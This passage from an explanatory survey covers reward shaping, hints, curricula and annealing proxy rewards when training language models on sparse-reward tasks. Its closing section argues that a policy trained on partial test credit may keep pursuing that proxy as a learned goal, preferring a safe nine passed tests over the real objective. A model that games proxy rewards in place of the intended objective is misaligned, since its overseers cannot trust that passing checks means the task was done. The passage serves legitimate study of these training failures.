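3. If all fail, the model reads the reference solution, writes a short plan from it, and tries again with the plan in the prompt.
4. If those attempts fail too, it writes a more informative plan, up to a third level.

The reward stays the same throughout, and the model receives no hints when tested. The current model writes the plans that serve as hints, so they change as it improves. In a test on very hard problems, these plans worked better than hints written before training, even when each problem had ten of those.

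Compared with plain GRPO, self-hinting raised average accuracy on the six benchmarks from 21.9 to 23.9 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, from 41.1 to 42.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 68.7 to 70.0 for Qwen3-4B. For Llama, the weakest model, the share of training problems it never solved fell from 40 to 30 per cent. It used fewer hints as training went on.

These gains are modest given the extra training time. Self-hinting took 2.3 times as long as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison fixed the number of training steps, so GRPO might have closed part of the gap with equal computing time. A faster version, which chose each problem's hint level from its earlier success rate, took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and gained between 0.2 and 1.1 points.

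### What hints achieve when most groups fail

*Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (Fu, 2026) compared eleven training methods on 20,830 mathematics problems with pictures. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that handles images and text, was correct on 3.6 per cent of attempts, and at the start of GRPO training between 85 and 97 per cent of groups of sampled answers contained no correct answer. Before training, Fu tested whether hints could help and found that giving the base model half of a reference solution raised its accuracy from 7.2 to 34.4 per cent.

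Training began with hints in 95 per cent of attempts and used none in the last 200 of its 500 steps. The table shows how accurate seven of the methods were after training, when tested without hints. DynaMath is a separate collection of problems.

| Method | Held-out hard problems | DynaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | about 0% | 25.8% |
| Plain GRPO | 41.0% | 27.5% |
| Hints | 51.4% | 31.2% |
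| Hints, plus imitation of the hint text | 52.0–52.4% | 30.8–32.9% |
| Guidance from a larger model, phased out | 49.6% | 30.6% |
| Hints and the larger model | 49.4% | 30.8% |
| PPO with an improved critic | 53.6% | 31.9% |

Hints added ten or eleven points on the hard problems and three to five on DynaMath. Also training the model to imitate the hint text made no clear difference, so the benefit came from exploring from a better starting point. Plain GRPO had already gained about 40 points, even though nearly every group failed at first. In each step, 8 to 38 of the 256 groups contained a success, which was enough for learning to start.

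The improved critic, which predicts a distribution over possible returns instead of a single number, worked as well as the hints, without using any. Combining hints with guidance from the larger model brought no further gain, presumably because both solve the same early problem.

An earlier experiment in the same project shows how much the benefit of hints depends on sparsity. The share of groups with only wrong answers began at 77 per cent there and fell to about 30 per cent. Two methods with hints scored 31.0 and 32.6 per cent, against 33.9 per cent for plain GRPO. Fu ran each of the eleven methods only once, and earlier repeated runs of GRPO had varied by about 2.5 points. A ten-point gain is well outside that range, but the ranking of the hint methods means little, as does a three-point difference on DynaMath for any single method.

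Gains are smaller in absolute terms where the model almost never succeeds. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) used 595 problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts. The model succeeded in 1.0 per cent of attempts at these problems after plain GRPO and 2.5 per cent after training with guidance, averaged over three runs. Average accuracy on three other collections rose from 27.8 to 30.8 per cent.

### Success that depends on the hint

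A model that fails to simplify an equation might receive the hint "try factoring the left-hand side", or it might receive the factors. Both can lead to a correct answer, but a model that is given the factors doesn't practise the step it was missing.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this dependence. For a correct attempt τ at question q with hint h, they define *hint reliance* as

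ρ = log π(τ | q, h) − log π(τ | q)

Reliance is zero if the model would have been equally likely to write the attempt without the hint. Let p_h be the pass rate with the hint, p the pass rate without it, and ρ the average over correct attempts. Xia and colleagues prove that

ρ = log(p_h / p) + D

where D measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct solutions. D is never negative, so

p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ)

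If half of the hinted attempts succeed and reliance is 2, the model must already succeed without the hint at least 7 per cent of the time. If reliance is 10, that minimum falls to about 0.002 per cent.

The formula also implies that reliance on hints is unavoidable for hard problems. A hint that raises the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.5 has a reliance of at least log 500, or about 6.2. The designer can only avoid giving more help than the group needs. The bound describes the model before the update and doesn't predict what the model will learn.

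Xia and colleagues trained a second model to write hints. Its reward was the probability of a mixed group, reduced according to reliance. For a question about a trapezium, a version trained without the reduction wrote a 97-word hint that set up the construction, and half of the attempts succeeded. The full version wrote a 27-word hint pointing to a critical triangle, and 13 per cent succeeded, which is still enough for a group of eight to be mixed about two times in three. Reliance climbed steadily during training when the reduction was left out. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.2 per cent on the same six benchmarks with the full method, 42.7 without the reduction and 41.1 with plain GRPO. Each training step took 2.6 times as long as in GRPO. In practice, the method divides reliance by the length of the attempt, so the proof motivates the reward but doesn't apply to it.

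A designer might hope to avoid the problem by generating an attempt with the hint and then raising its probability without the hint. Liao and colleagues tried this, and average accuracy fell from 59.2 to 56.5 per cent. The attempts no longer came from the policy that the update assumed. The standard correction multiplies each attempt's contribution by

π(τ | q) / π(τ | q, h) = e^(−ρ)

*Off-Context GRPO* uses a weighted objective of this kind, which gives less weight to attempts that relied more on the hint. At a reliance of 6.2, the weight is 0.002.

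POPE directly tests whether skill learned with a hint carries over to solving problems without one. Qu and colleagues think it does because reasoning models revisit earlier steps. While continuing from a human-written opening, the model reworks parts of it, and so learns to succeed from points it can also reach unaided. To check this, they told the model to continue without repeating or mentioning anything in the opening. It then solved more problems with the opening and fewer without it. The instruction may have changed other habits too, but the result shows that a model can get better at solving problems with a hint while getting worse without one.

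### Easier tasks and the star-graph study

A designer can add easier tasks instead of helping with a hard one. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a case in which the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never succeeded at the hard task, which was to find paths in star graphs with ten branches of length ten. A star graph has a central node with several branches of equal length. The prompt lists the connections and names the centre and the tip of one branch, and the model must write out the path between them. Only a completely correct path earns a reward.

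Ordinary group training failed, as expected. So did three methods meant to get more out of sparse rewards:

- VinePPO gives each step credit for the change in the model's chance of success, which it estimates by completing the answer several times before and after the step.
- Progress rewards, the method of Setlur and colleagues, measure this change with a separate prover.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for succeeding at least once in N attempts, which should encourage more varied attempts.

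All four methods learned to solve graphs with three branches of length three, where the model began with a success rate of about 20 per cent, so the implementations worked. On the hard graphs their success rate stayed at zero, even though VinePPO and progress rewards trained for about five times as long as the others.

Step credit failed because the estimated chance of success was zero before and after every step. In the diversity method, a failure rate close to 1 produced very large negative updates, and the model began to repeat the same characters. A stronger KL penalty stopped the repetition, but the model still learned nothing.

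Prakash and Buvanesh then supplied provers that could do the task. One, trained on graphs with five branches of length five, solved about 65 per cent of the hard graphs and gave non-zero step signals about 50 per cent of the time. The other, trained on a mixture of those and the hard graphs, solved about 85 per cent and gave non-zero step signals about 60 per cent of the time. The model still never succeeded, and its answers often degenerated into repetition. Prakash and Buvanesh believe the provers were too different from the model being trained. A step that helps a capable prover may not help a model that can't carry out the rest.

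What worked was to keep the ordinary algorithm and the all-or-nothing reward, and to add easier graphs in equal proportion.

| Graphs added to the ten-by-ten graphs | Solved ten-by-ten? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of length five | Yes | Searched the branches |
| Two branches of length five | No | Often tried two branches, then answered |
| Five branches of length two | No | Looked up the answer in the list, without backtracking |
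| All three kinds | Yes | Solved every kind in the mixture |

Both unsuccessful mixtures levelled off at an average reward of about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Two-branch graphs don't require searching many branches, and short graphs don't require following a branch and returning, but five-by-five graphs require both. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that once the model has learned such routines, it searches among them instead of among single tokens, which is a far smaller search. The first prover's results support this explanation, since it had trained only on five-by-five graphs but solved most of the ten-by-ten ones.

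The study used one small model and one artificial task in which a single procedure solves every size of graph. Its finding that step credit is useless when no continuation succeeds holds for any task. The failure of the two provers is less general, because better-matched ones might have worked. The study also did not try partial credit for the correct part of a path, though the checker could easily have computed it. Its advice to mix in tasks of every available difficulty works only if the model can solve some of them and learn something from them that the hard task needs.

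### When easier tasks help and when they get in the way

In POPE's experiments on mathematics, easy problems had the opposite effect. Adding 1,000 of them to plain training cut the success rate on the hard problems from 13.6 to 2.2 per cent. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, a network's tendency to keep improving on tasks where it already earns reward, at the expense of tasks where it earns little. Eight attempts at a problem with a pass rate of 30 per cent include both successes and failures 94 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent of the time when the pass rate is 0.57 per cent. The easy problem therefore influences the network far more often.

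How closely the tasks are related also matters. When Qu and colleagues trained on one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, and a closely related one did much less harm. This may reconcile the two studies, because five-by-five and ten-by-ten graphs need the same procedure and two competition problems usually do not. A hard problem with its opening supplied is an easier problem very closely related to the original, and adding such problems restored most of the loss. The easy problems were still useful elsewhere, and adding 1,000 of them raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 49.6 to 61.9 per cent.

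Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analysed the question mathematically. Their learner chooses a single number on each attempt, drawn from a bell curve around its current guess, and tries to hit a target. With a dense reward, which falls steadily with distance from the target, the learning time grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance, and a curriculum makes little difference. With a sparse reward, which is close to zero except near the target, the learning time in the simplest case grows roughly as

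e^(d²/2) / d²

Here d is the starting distance divided by the effective width of the target. That width depends on both the reward and the spread of the learner's guesses. Increasing d from 4 to 6 makes learning take roughly 10,000 times as long. A curriculum that starts with a wider target avoids most of this delay.

The second reason for a curriculum is that a learner can get stuck at a competing optimum. Vastola and colleagues penalize effort, which makes doing nothing the safest choice. If the target is narrow, the average return has one peak at doing nothing and another at the target. A learner that starts near the first peak climbs it and stays there, much as the robot arm learned not to touch the box. If the target is wide enough, the only peak lies between those two points, so climbing it moves the learner away from doing nothing.

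The schedule has to narrow the target at the right time. In the simulations, the learner's guesses started out widely spread, which in this model has the same effect as a wide target. The learner gave up if the spread shrank while it was still on the wrong side, but the slope towards the target stayed shallow if the spread never shrank enough. Schedules that adapted to the learner's progress could be faster than ones that changed at a constant rate.

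This analysis is consistent with Fu's finding that hints helped only on the sparser of the two problem sets. It cannot explain why the model learned the right routine from five-by-five graphs, because the learner in the analysis takes one action per attempt and has no routines to learn. An easier task can also create a competing optimum. In the mixture with two-branch graphs, trying two branches earned half of the available reward, and the model never moved on to searching all ten.

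## Annealing from the hint to the true objective

Christiano's proposal requires the designer to take the hint away during training and leave the learner with the true objective. When the hint is a proxy reward P and the true reward is R, the usual method is to train on a weighted average of the two:

R_α = αP + (1 − α)R

The weight α starts at or near 1 and falls to 0. Designers apply the same idea to other kinds of help when they raise a discount factor during training or gradually withdraw hints from prompts. There are three main ways to lower α:

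| Schedule | Weight α at training step t | When the proxy disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 − t/T, then 0 after step T | Gradually, by step T |
| Single switch | 1 before step T, 0 afterwards | All at once, at step T |
| Triggered by performance | Falls when some measurement passes a threshold | When the learner is ready, or never |

*CompetEvo* (2024), which trains simulated fighters over many generations, lowers α in a straight line. Its α is the fraction of a preset number of generations still remaining, so once those generations are over, only winning and losing count. A designer could instead use a performance trigger, lowering α whenever the pass rate exceeds 5 per cent or switching to the true objective once the proxy score stops rising. Such triggers adapt to the learner, but one based on the pass rate never fires if training on the proxy produces no successes.

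### How a mixed reward ranks two programs

Suppose a model has two approaches to the date-sorting task. Approach A always produces a program that passes nine of the ten tests. Approach B produces a program that passes all ten tests in 30 per cent of attempts and a program that passes only two in the rest. The proxy is the share of tests passed.

| Average reward | Approach A | Approach B |
|---|---|---|
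| Proxy | 0.9 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 |
| True reward | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mixture | 0.9α | 0.3 + 0.14α |

A scores higher until α falls to about 0.39, the point where 0.76α equals 0.3. On a linear schedule, the wrong approach therefore earns more reward for the first 61 per cent of the time.

If each update moves the log odds of A against B in proportion to the gap between their average rewards, the last 39 per cent of the schedule undoes only about two fifths of the earlier shift towards A. The learner then needs a further 0.27T steps on the true reward just to return to its original odds.

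That calculation assumes that the learner has both averages, but a real learner has only its samples. If the probability of B has fallen to 0.0001 by the time α reaches 0.39, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.00003, and a group of 16 contains a success about 0.05 per cent of the time. Lowering α further makes B more valuable but does not make the model write it. With one group per step, the chance of at least one success in 450 steps is about 19 per cent.

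Annealing therefore works only if the hint phase leaves the model using the right approach often enough to succeed occasionally once α is low enough to favour it.

GRPO makes a gradual schedule more abrupt. In a group with fifteen A programs and one B program, only the order of the rewards matters, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and their size cancels out. For any α above 0, the B program gets an advantage of +3.87 if it passes every test and −3.87 if it doesn't. It fails 70 per cent of the time, so its average advantage is about −1.55, even at α = 0.01. The penalty for failure disappears only when α reaches 0. For a rare approach, a linear schedule therefore has nearly the same effect as switching α to 0 in one step at the end. Versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation keep the threshold at 0.39.

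### The DELTA experiment

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking result for a single switch. Sun and colleagues built DELTA, a collection of synthetic programming problems, to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a procedure it never carries out on its own. The main experiment uses Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language. One kind of instruction removes a colour from the front of the tape and chooses the next step based on that colour, and another adds a colour to the end. Because they invented both the language and the problems, the model could not have seen solutions during pretraining.

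In the HAS family of problems, a program must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. There were 742 training problems and 100 test problems. The 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a success rate of zero even with 128 attempts per problem. Over 100 problems, that would be 12,800 failures, which suggests an average pass rate below about 0.02 per cent.

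Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, and the team compared three rewards:

1. With a pass/fail reward throughout, GRPO made no progress.
2. With a reward for the share of tests passed, the model improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps. Fewer than 0.01 per cent of its programs passed every test.
3. With the per-test reward as a warm-up, followed by a switch to pass/fail, the pass rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps. It then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

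Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise *grokking*, a term for networks that abruptly start to generalise after a long period without visible progress.

The model probably had some successes during the flat period. At a pass rate of 0.01 per cent, 768 attempts per step produce a success about every 13 steps, or about 35 in 450 steps. GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 16 a large advantage, so each one affects training. But gradual growth doesn't explain the abrupt rise. A pass rate that climbs from 0.01 to 1 per cent in 450 steps doubles about every 68 steps, and at that pace it would take almost 400 more steps to reach 50 per cent. The abrupt rise fits the team's view that the model discovered a strategy that solves the whole family.

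A shared strategy also makes success easier to reach than in the example with programs A and B. If each of the 48 groups in a step had a 0.05 per cent chance of finding the shared strategy, 450 steps would produce about ten successes.

The result counts against a strong reading of Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning only makes solutions the model can already produce more likely. But the warm-up also supplied information that a pass/fail reward lacks, and neither reward was enough on its own. The per-test reward trained the model until it could occasionally succeed, and the pass/fail reward then steered it away from programs that were only partly correct.

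Sun and colleagues tried two ways to shorten the flat period. First, they stored successful attempts and added up to three of the most recent ones to the group whenever the same problem came up. The rise began earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level, probably because older versions of the model had written the stored attempts. They then also gave the model feedback by replacing the end marker of a failed attempt with the failed tests and letting the model continue. This also made the rise begin earlier, but training became less stable. The model often kept its original wrong solution even after seeing which tests had failed.

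Training on easier problems could replace the warm-up, but only for some choices of problem. The team first trained the model on basic Manufactoria problems, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model almost completely mastered HAS after training on a family about matching colour patterns, but its pass rate stayed low after a family that treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers. Prakash and Buvanesh likewise found on star graphs that easier tasks helped only when they required the same procedure as the hard task.

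The warm-up itself failed on a harder family called PREPEND. The per-test reward rose slightly and levelled off, while the pass rate stayed at zero. Passing a larger share of tests therefore does not guarantee that passing all of them is within reach.

The main pattern recurred with a different model, Nemotron-14B, on HAS. On the pattern-matching family, where Qwen3-4B already succeeded occasionally, a 100-step warm-up made training faster and steadier than pass/fail rewards from the start, which produced slow progress and occasional setbacks. However, a run that continued long after the model had mastered these problems eventually collapsed. Sun and colleagues recommend stopping early or stabilising the training.

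A long plateau can occur without a switch in reward. On another set of problems, which ask for programs that simulate bouncing balls, the model trained on the pass/fail reward alone. Although it already solved some of the easier problems, its pass rate stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to around 70 per cent.

The experiments do not show that a single switch is the best schedule. The team did not compare it with a linear schedule or vary the timing of the switch on HAS. They also used only one random seed, so the length of the flat period could differ in another run.

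### Improving on what the proxy teaches

In DELTA, the model had hardly any successes when training switched to the true reward. Annealing can also help when a proxy already produces successful but mediocre solutions.

*AlphaCNOT* (Cossio, Lizzio Bosco and colleagues, 2026) trains a learner to build quantum circuits with as few CNOT gates as possible, because these gates are error-prone. A CNOT gate flips one quantum bit, or qubit, depending on the value of another. A table of zeros and ones represents the circuit, and each move applies a gate, which adds one row of the table to another. The learner has to reach the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, in the fewest moves. It combines a neural network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does in chess.

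The proxy scores each step by how many entries still differ from the identity matrix. It guides an untrained learner but can teach it to be greedy and miss the shortest route, which may temporarily increase the number of differences. Cossio and colleagues therefore used the proxy for the first half of training, then switched to a reward of 1 for reaching the identity and 0 otherwise. As in Sutton and Barto's maze, such a reward favours short solutions only with discounting or a limit on the number of moves. The table compares the average number of gates (fewer is better) with the switch and with the proxy throughout.

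| Qubits | One attempt, proxy only | One attempt, with switch | Best of 100, proxy only | Best of 100, with switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.32 | 5.29 | 5.32 | 5.28 |
| 5 | 8.42 | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.06 |
| 6 | 12.07 | 11.50 | 11.38 | 10.97 |
| 7 | 16.79 | 16.15 | 15.49 | 14.99 |
| 8 | 23.28 | 23.05 | 20.11 | 20.62 |

The switch shortened the circuits from single attempts by 0.6 to 4.7 per cent. These reductions matter more than their size suggests, because the proxy already gave nearly optimal circuits in the smaller cases. For five qubits, the shortest possible circuits average 8.01 gates, and the switch removed well over half of the gates in excess of that.

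Cossio and colleagues report larger reductions, of 9 to 15 per cent, for hardware on which only some pairs of qubits can interact. In these experiments they switched from the proxy to the true objective after 80 per cent of training and compared circuits before and after the switch. Some of the reduction may come from the extra training, because they had no control group that continued with the proxy.

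The exception is the best of 100 attempts with eight qubits, where the learner trained only on the proxy did better. Its single attempts were slightly worse, so its solutions must have varied more. The switch may have narrowed the range of solutions, as training with outcome rewards did in Yue and colleagues' experiments.

The benefit of the switch also depended on the amount of search. In tests with five qubits, a standard-size network that simulated 50 continuations for each move used 8.11 gates with the switch and 8.35 without it. With one simulation per move, it used 9.59 and 9.63. This may be because tree search tries moves that the policy alone would seldom choose, so it could still find shorter routes after the proxy phase.

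Annealing had already worked in simulated contests almost a decade earlier. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained four-legged and humanoid figures to wrestle, race past each other, and take or defend penalty kicks. The winner received 1,000 points and the loser −1,000. An untrained figure cannot walk, so it almost never wins by chance. So at first, the figures also received rewards at every step for things like standing, moving forward or approaching the ball.

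The team annealed these movement rewards linearly to zero over 500 rounds, or 1,000 for the penalty kicks, which was typically the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. Each round contained 409,600 time steps, so even the shorter schedule provided movement rewards for about 200 million steps.

To test the annealing, Bansal and colleagues trained other figures throughout on the sum of the movement and contest rewards. The figures with annealed rewards clearly beat them in both wrestling and penalty kicks. In wrestling, the unannealed figures learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. In penalty kicks, the unannealed goalkeeper learned mainly to stay upright, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of shooting, which was easy to stop.

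This is good evidence against leaving the movement rewards in place. The contest reward was also unusually well suited to replacing them, because each figure faced earlier versions of its opponent. As in OpenAI Five's self-play, the reward was no longer sparse once both figures could move. A pass/fail programming task doesn't get easier when the model is weak.

### Methods that set the weight during training

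A fixed schedule requires the designer to guess how long the learner will need help. Several methods reduce this guesswork or adjust the weight according to the true reward.

*Policy-invariant explicit shaping* keeps the advice out of the reward. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* after finding an error in an earlier method that turned arbitrary advice into a changing potential. When the potential depends on actions, the learner has to correct for its current value to keep the best policy the same. Supporters of the earlier method had argued that starting the potential at zero was enough. Making the correction restored the guarantee that the best policy would stay the same, but then even good advice slowed learning.

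The new method learns two tables. Q(s, a) estimates the long-term true reward of an action, and Ψ(s, a) estimates how much approval from the adviser will follow it. The learner usually chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ξΨ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice has no direct influence after C episodes. The advice changes only the choice of actions, and Q always estimates the true reward.

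Behboudian and colleagues tested it first in a grid of four squares, where a bad adviser rewarded every move away from the goal. The learner still found the best route. With good advice, it learned faster than without any, and the benefit was clearer in a larger grid and when the task was balancing a pole on a cart. But the best schedule depended on the quality of the advice. Among the values they tried for the small grid, C = 5 worked best with bad advice and C = 50 with good advice. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose C this way. The learner is also guaranteed to recover only eventually, and only if it keeps exploring.

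*Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization*, or EIPO, adjusts the weight by comparing two policies. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, designed it for novelty bonuses. One policy trains only on the true reward. The other trains on

(1 + μ) × true reward + bonus

subject to the requirement that it earn as much true reward as the best possible policy. Nobody knows how much that is, so the method uses the first policy as a stand-in. If J is the average true return, the weight changes by

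μ ← μ − β[J(policy with bonus) − J(policy without bonus)]

where β is a small step size. If the bonus lowers the true return, μ rises and the bonus counts for less. If the bonus helps, μ falls. In terms of the mixed reward, α equals 1/(2 + μ), so it starts at no more than one half and never quite reaches zero.

Across 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 65 per cent chance of beating training on the true reward alone, compared with 49 per cent for a constant bonus. Chen and colleagues also tried reducing the bonus linearly, which did better than keeping it constant, but EIPO had a 59 per cent chance of beating that too. In most games the weight on the true reward rose during training, as it would under an annealing schedule. In some it fell, which cannot happen under a schedule that only reduces the bonus, and in the game Carnival a late fall coincided with a jump in the score.

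These results are weaker evidence about sparse-reward tasks. On the games where the bonus was most useful, EIPO, the straight-line schedule and the constant bonus had similar average scores, with very wide margins of error. Much of EIPO's advantage came from games where a bonus is mainly a distraction.

*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) presents HEPO, which compares the main policy with one trained only on the proxy reward, rather than one trained only on the true reward. When the true reward is sparse, a policy trained only on it may learn nothing, so matching that policy is a weak requirement. The main policy maximises the sum of the true and proxy rewards, and μ rises whenever it earns less true reward than the proxy-only policy. Both policies learn from the same attempts, so the method needs no extra data.

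On 29 simulated robot tasks, HEPO had a 62 per cent chance of beating a policy trained on the proxy reward alone, even though experts had carefully designed the proxies. EIPO and heuristic-guided reinforcement learning, which phases out its heuristic on a schedule, did better than training on the true reward alone but not better than training on the proxy alone. Potential-based shaping did no better than training on the true reward alone.

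The comparison put the last two methods at a disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues used the single-step proxy reward both as the potential and as the estimate of long-term value. A robot's reward for its current position or speed may be a poor estimate of its future success. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these methods perform with a good estimate of value.

Lee and colleagues also asked twelve graduate students to write proxy rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Two had the wrong sign and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where the benchmark's own proxy scores 1, HEPO averaged 0.94 across the twelve proxies, compared with 0.44 for ordinary training on the same proxies, and did significantly better on nine of them. This suggests that comparing policies by their true reward can compensate for a badly designed proxy.

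But the comparison fails if the proxy-only policy never succeeds. In the example with programs A and B, that policy learns A and earns a true reward of 0, so the main policy can meet HEPO's requirement without ever succeeding. With μ = 0, A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.74, so the main policy also learns A. Both policies then have a true return of 0 and μ stays at 0, although B would score higher than A if μ exceeded about 0.53. EIPO has the same problem unless its policy without the proxy happens to find B. These methods can correct the weight only after a policy has succeeded. Lee and colleagues add that HEPO isn't guaranteed to reach the best policy and that training two policies may take too much memory for large language models.

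Another approach is to learn the weights directly. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) trains the policy on

R(s, a) + z(s, a) · F(s, a)

where F is the designer's shaping reward and z is a weight that can differ for every state and action. The method adjusts z to increase the true reward that the resulting policy earns. It can therefore keep the useful parts of the shaping reward and suppress the rest, whereas a schedule weakens everything together. The optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues has the same structure, with one search inside another.

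*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that this two-level problem makes sense only if, for each shaping reward, there is a single best policy or all the best policies earn the same true reward. Otherwise, the same shaping reward could produce policies with different true rewards.

Even when the problem makes sense, the search for weights can itself have a sparse reward. Suppose a fully trained learner chooses whichever of programs A and B scores higher on R + zP, where z is the only weight. It chooses B if z is below about 0.65 and A otherwise, so its true reward drops from 0.3 to 0 at that point. At z = 1, a small change in z doesn't affect the true reward, so it doesn't show whether to raise or lower z.

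### What goes wrong at the handover

Changing the reward can disrupt learning even when the schedule is sensible. One cause is that the critic, the network that estimates values in PPO, has learned the values of the old reward. Suppose it has learned that a typical half-written program will pass 70 per cent of the tests. After a switch to pass/fail, nearly every program earns 0, so its actions appear to have an advantage of −0.7. The updates then discourage whatever the model writes, including good openings. If each update removes 1 per cent of the critic's error, reducing the error from 0.7 to 0.01 takes about 420 updates.

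A straight line gives the critic time to adjust. Another solution is to train separate critics for the proxy and the true reward. For any fixed policy, the value of the mixture is

V_α = αV_P + (1 − α)V_R

so a change in α then requires no relearning. EIPO and HEPO already estimate values for different rewards separately. GRPO has no critic, so DELTA's sudden switch avoided this problem.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) names two more parts of modern systems, the replay buffer and reward normalisation, that affect whether guarantees about changing rewards still hold. The replay buffer stores past experience from which methods such as Q-learning train. If it contains only mixed rewards, old entries keep the α that applied when the learner collected them. The designer can avoid this by storing the two rewards separately and mixing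 them with the current α whenever the learner uses them. Reward normalisation rescales rewards to a standard size. If the true reward is always 0 and α falls from 1 to 0.1, normalisation can scale the remaining proxy back up to its former strength, as GRPO does when it divides by the standard deviation within a group. Bahrpeyma considers it an open question how fast a reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

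A second cause of failure is lost exploration, which is why the model could no longer find approach B in the date-sorting example. A penalty for moving far from the original model can slow this decline in exploration, but it also preserves the original model's failures. Storing the occasional complete success, as in DELTA's replay experiment, is more selective, but the designer must check for true success during the proxy phase, even while α is 1.

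If the switch comes too early, every attempt still fails and gets the same reward, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. The policy may spend most of its training perfecting nine tests out of ten if the switch comes too late. In DELTA, the per-test reward stopped improving after about 100 steps, so a longer warm-up would have helped little and might have reduced the variety of the model's attempts. A trigger set at a pass rate of 1 per cent would never have ended the warm-up.

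Before switching to the true reward, a designer can sample attempts to check whether the model ever succeeds. If the true pass rate is at least 0.1 per cent, 3,072 attempts, or four training steps at DELTA's batch size, will include a success at least 95 per cent of the time. If every attempt fails, that is a warning, but it does not prove that the switch will fail, since DELTA's model may well have had a pass rate below 0.1 per cent when it changed rewards. A test that takes more compute is to copy the model at several points in the warm-up, train each copy on the true reward, and see which ones start to improve.

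## What the hint leaves behind in the trained policy

Annealing removes the hint from the reward, but it doesn't undo the updates the hint caused. Suppose a model learns date sorting with partial credit for each test passed, then trains for a long time on the pass/fail reward. It may still differ in three ways from a model that never had partial credit.

The trained policy may keep a habit it learned from partial credit. For example, if a program that crashed on one test lost the credit for the rest, the model may have learned to wrap every program in error-handling code. The wrapper makes no difference to a program that passes all ten tests, so the pass/fail reward never discourages it.

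The trained model may be stuck at a *local optimum*, writing programs that reliably pass nine of ten tests although another approach would sometimes pass all ten. The other approach would earn more true reward, but the model no longer tries it.

Or it may have a *learned goal*, such as passing as many tests as possible. If the model can pass all ten tests on every training task, this goal and the true objective lead to the same programs. They differ only on a harder task, where the model would choose a safe nine over a gamble on ten. ("Goal" is shorthand here. It means that the policy acts competently in new situations, as if it were maximising a particular reward.)

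| What remains | Cost under the true reward in training | Where a designer would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Costless habit | None | In the form of the output, or in a new setting where the habit matters |
| Local optimum | Lower reward than another policy would earn | In the training score, if there is a better policy to compare |
| Learned goal | None | In new tasks where the proxy and the objective conflict |

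A local optimum is the handover failure described earlier, and annealing can prevent it if the learner keeps exploring. Gupta and colleagues tested this with a misleading shaping reward. Their learner got stuck when they simply added the shaping to the task's reward, but it reached the best policy when they divided the shaping's influence on each action by the square root of the number of times the learner had tried that action. After 100 tries of an action, the shaping had a tenth of its original weight. They tested the learner on the same task it had trained on, so the experiment could not show whether it had adopted the hint as a goal.

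### Why the true reward may not remove a proxy

The argument that a proxy can survive as a goal has three premises:

1. Early rewards shape what the policy learns to pursue.
2. Later training corrects only behaviour that earns a different reward on the training tasks.
3. On those tasks, pursuing the proxy can earn as much as pursuing the true objective.

If all three hold, a policy that learned to pursue the proxy can, but need not, keep pursuing it throughout training on the true objective. This is compatible with Christiano's view of proxies as information, because his view concerns how a designer should define the problem. The designer's definition doesn't determine what a neural network learns, since the network has no separate places for information about a task and for a goal.

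Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gave an influential argument for the first premise in 2022. In policy-gradient methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and the policy need not represent the reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, training for reward favours seeking red objects as much as seeking the goal. Turner concludes that a trained policy does not, in general, aim at reward.

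This makes the order of rewards important, because later updates start from the policy that earlier ones produced. But it also weakens the case that the policy has learned to pursue the proxy. If a policy trained on the pass/fail reward doesn't necessarily aim to pass every test, one trained on partial credit doesn't necessarily aim for partial credit. Training on partial credit may simply strengthen good programming.

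The second premise follows from the policy gradient. Let q be the probability that the model adds the error-handling wrapper, and let z be the log odds of adding it. If the choice affects nothing else, the slope of the average reward J is

dJ/dz = q(1 − q) × (average reward with the wrapper − average reward without it)

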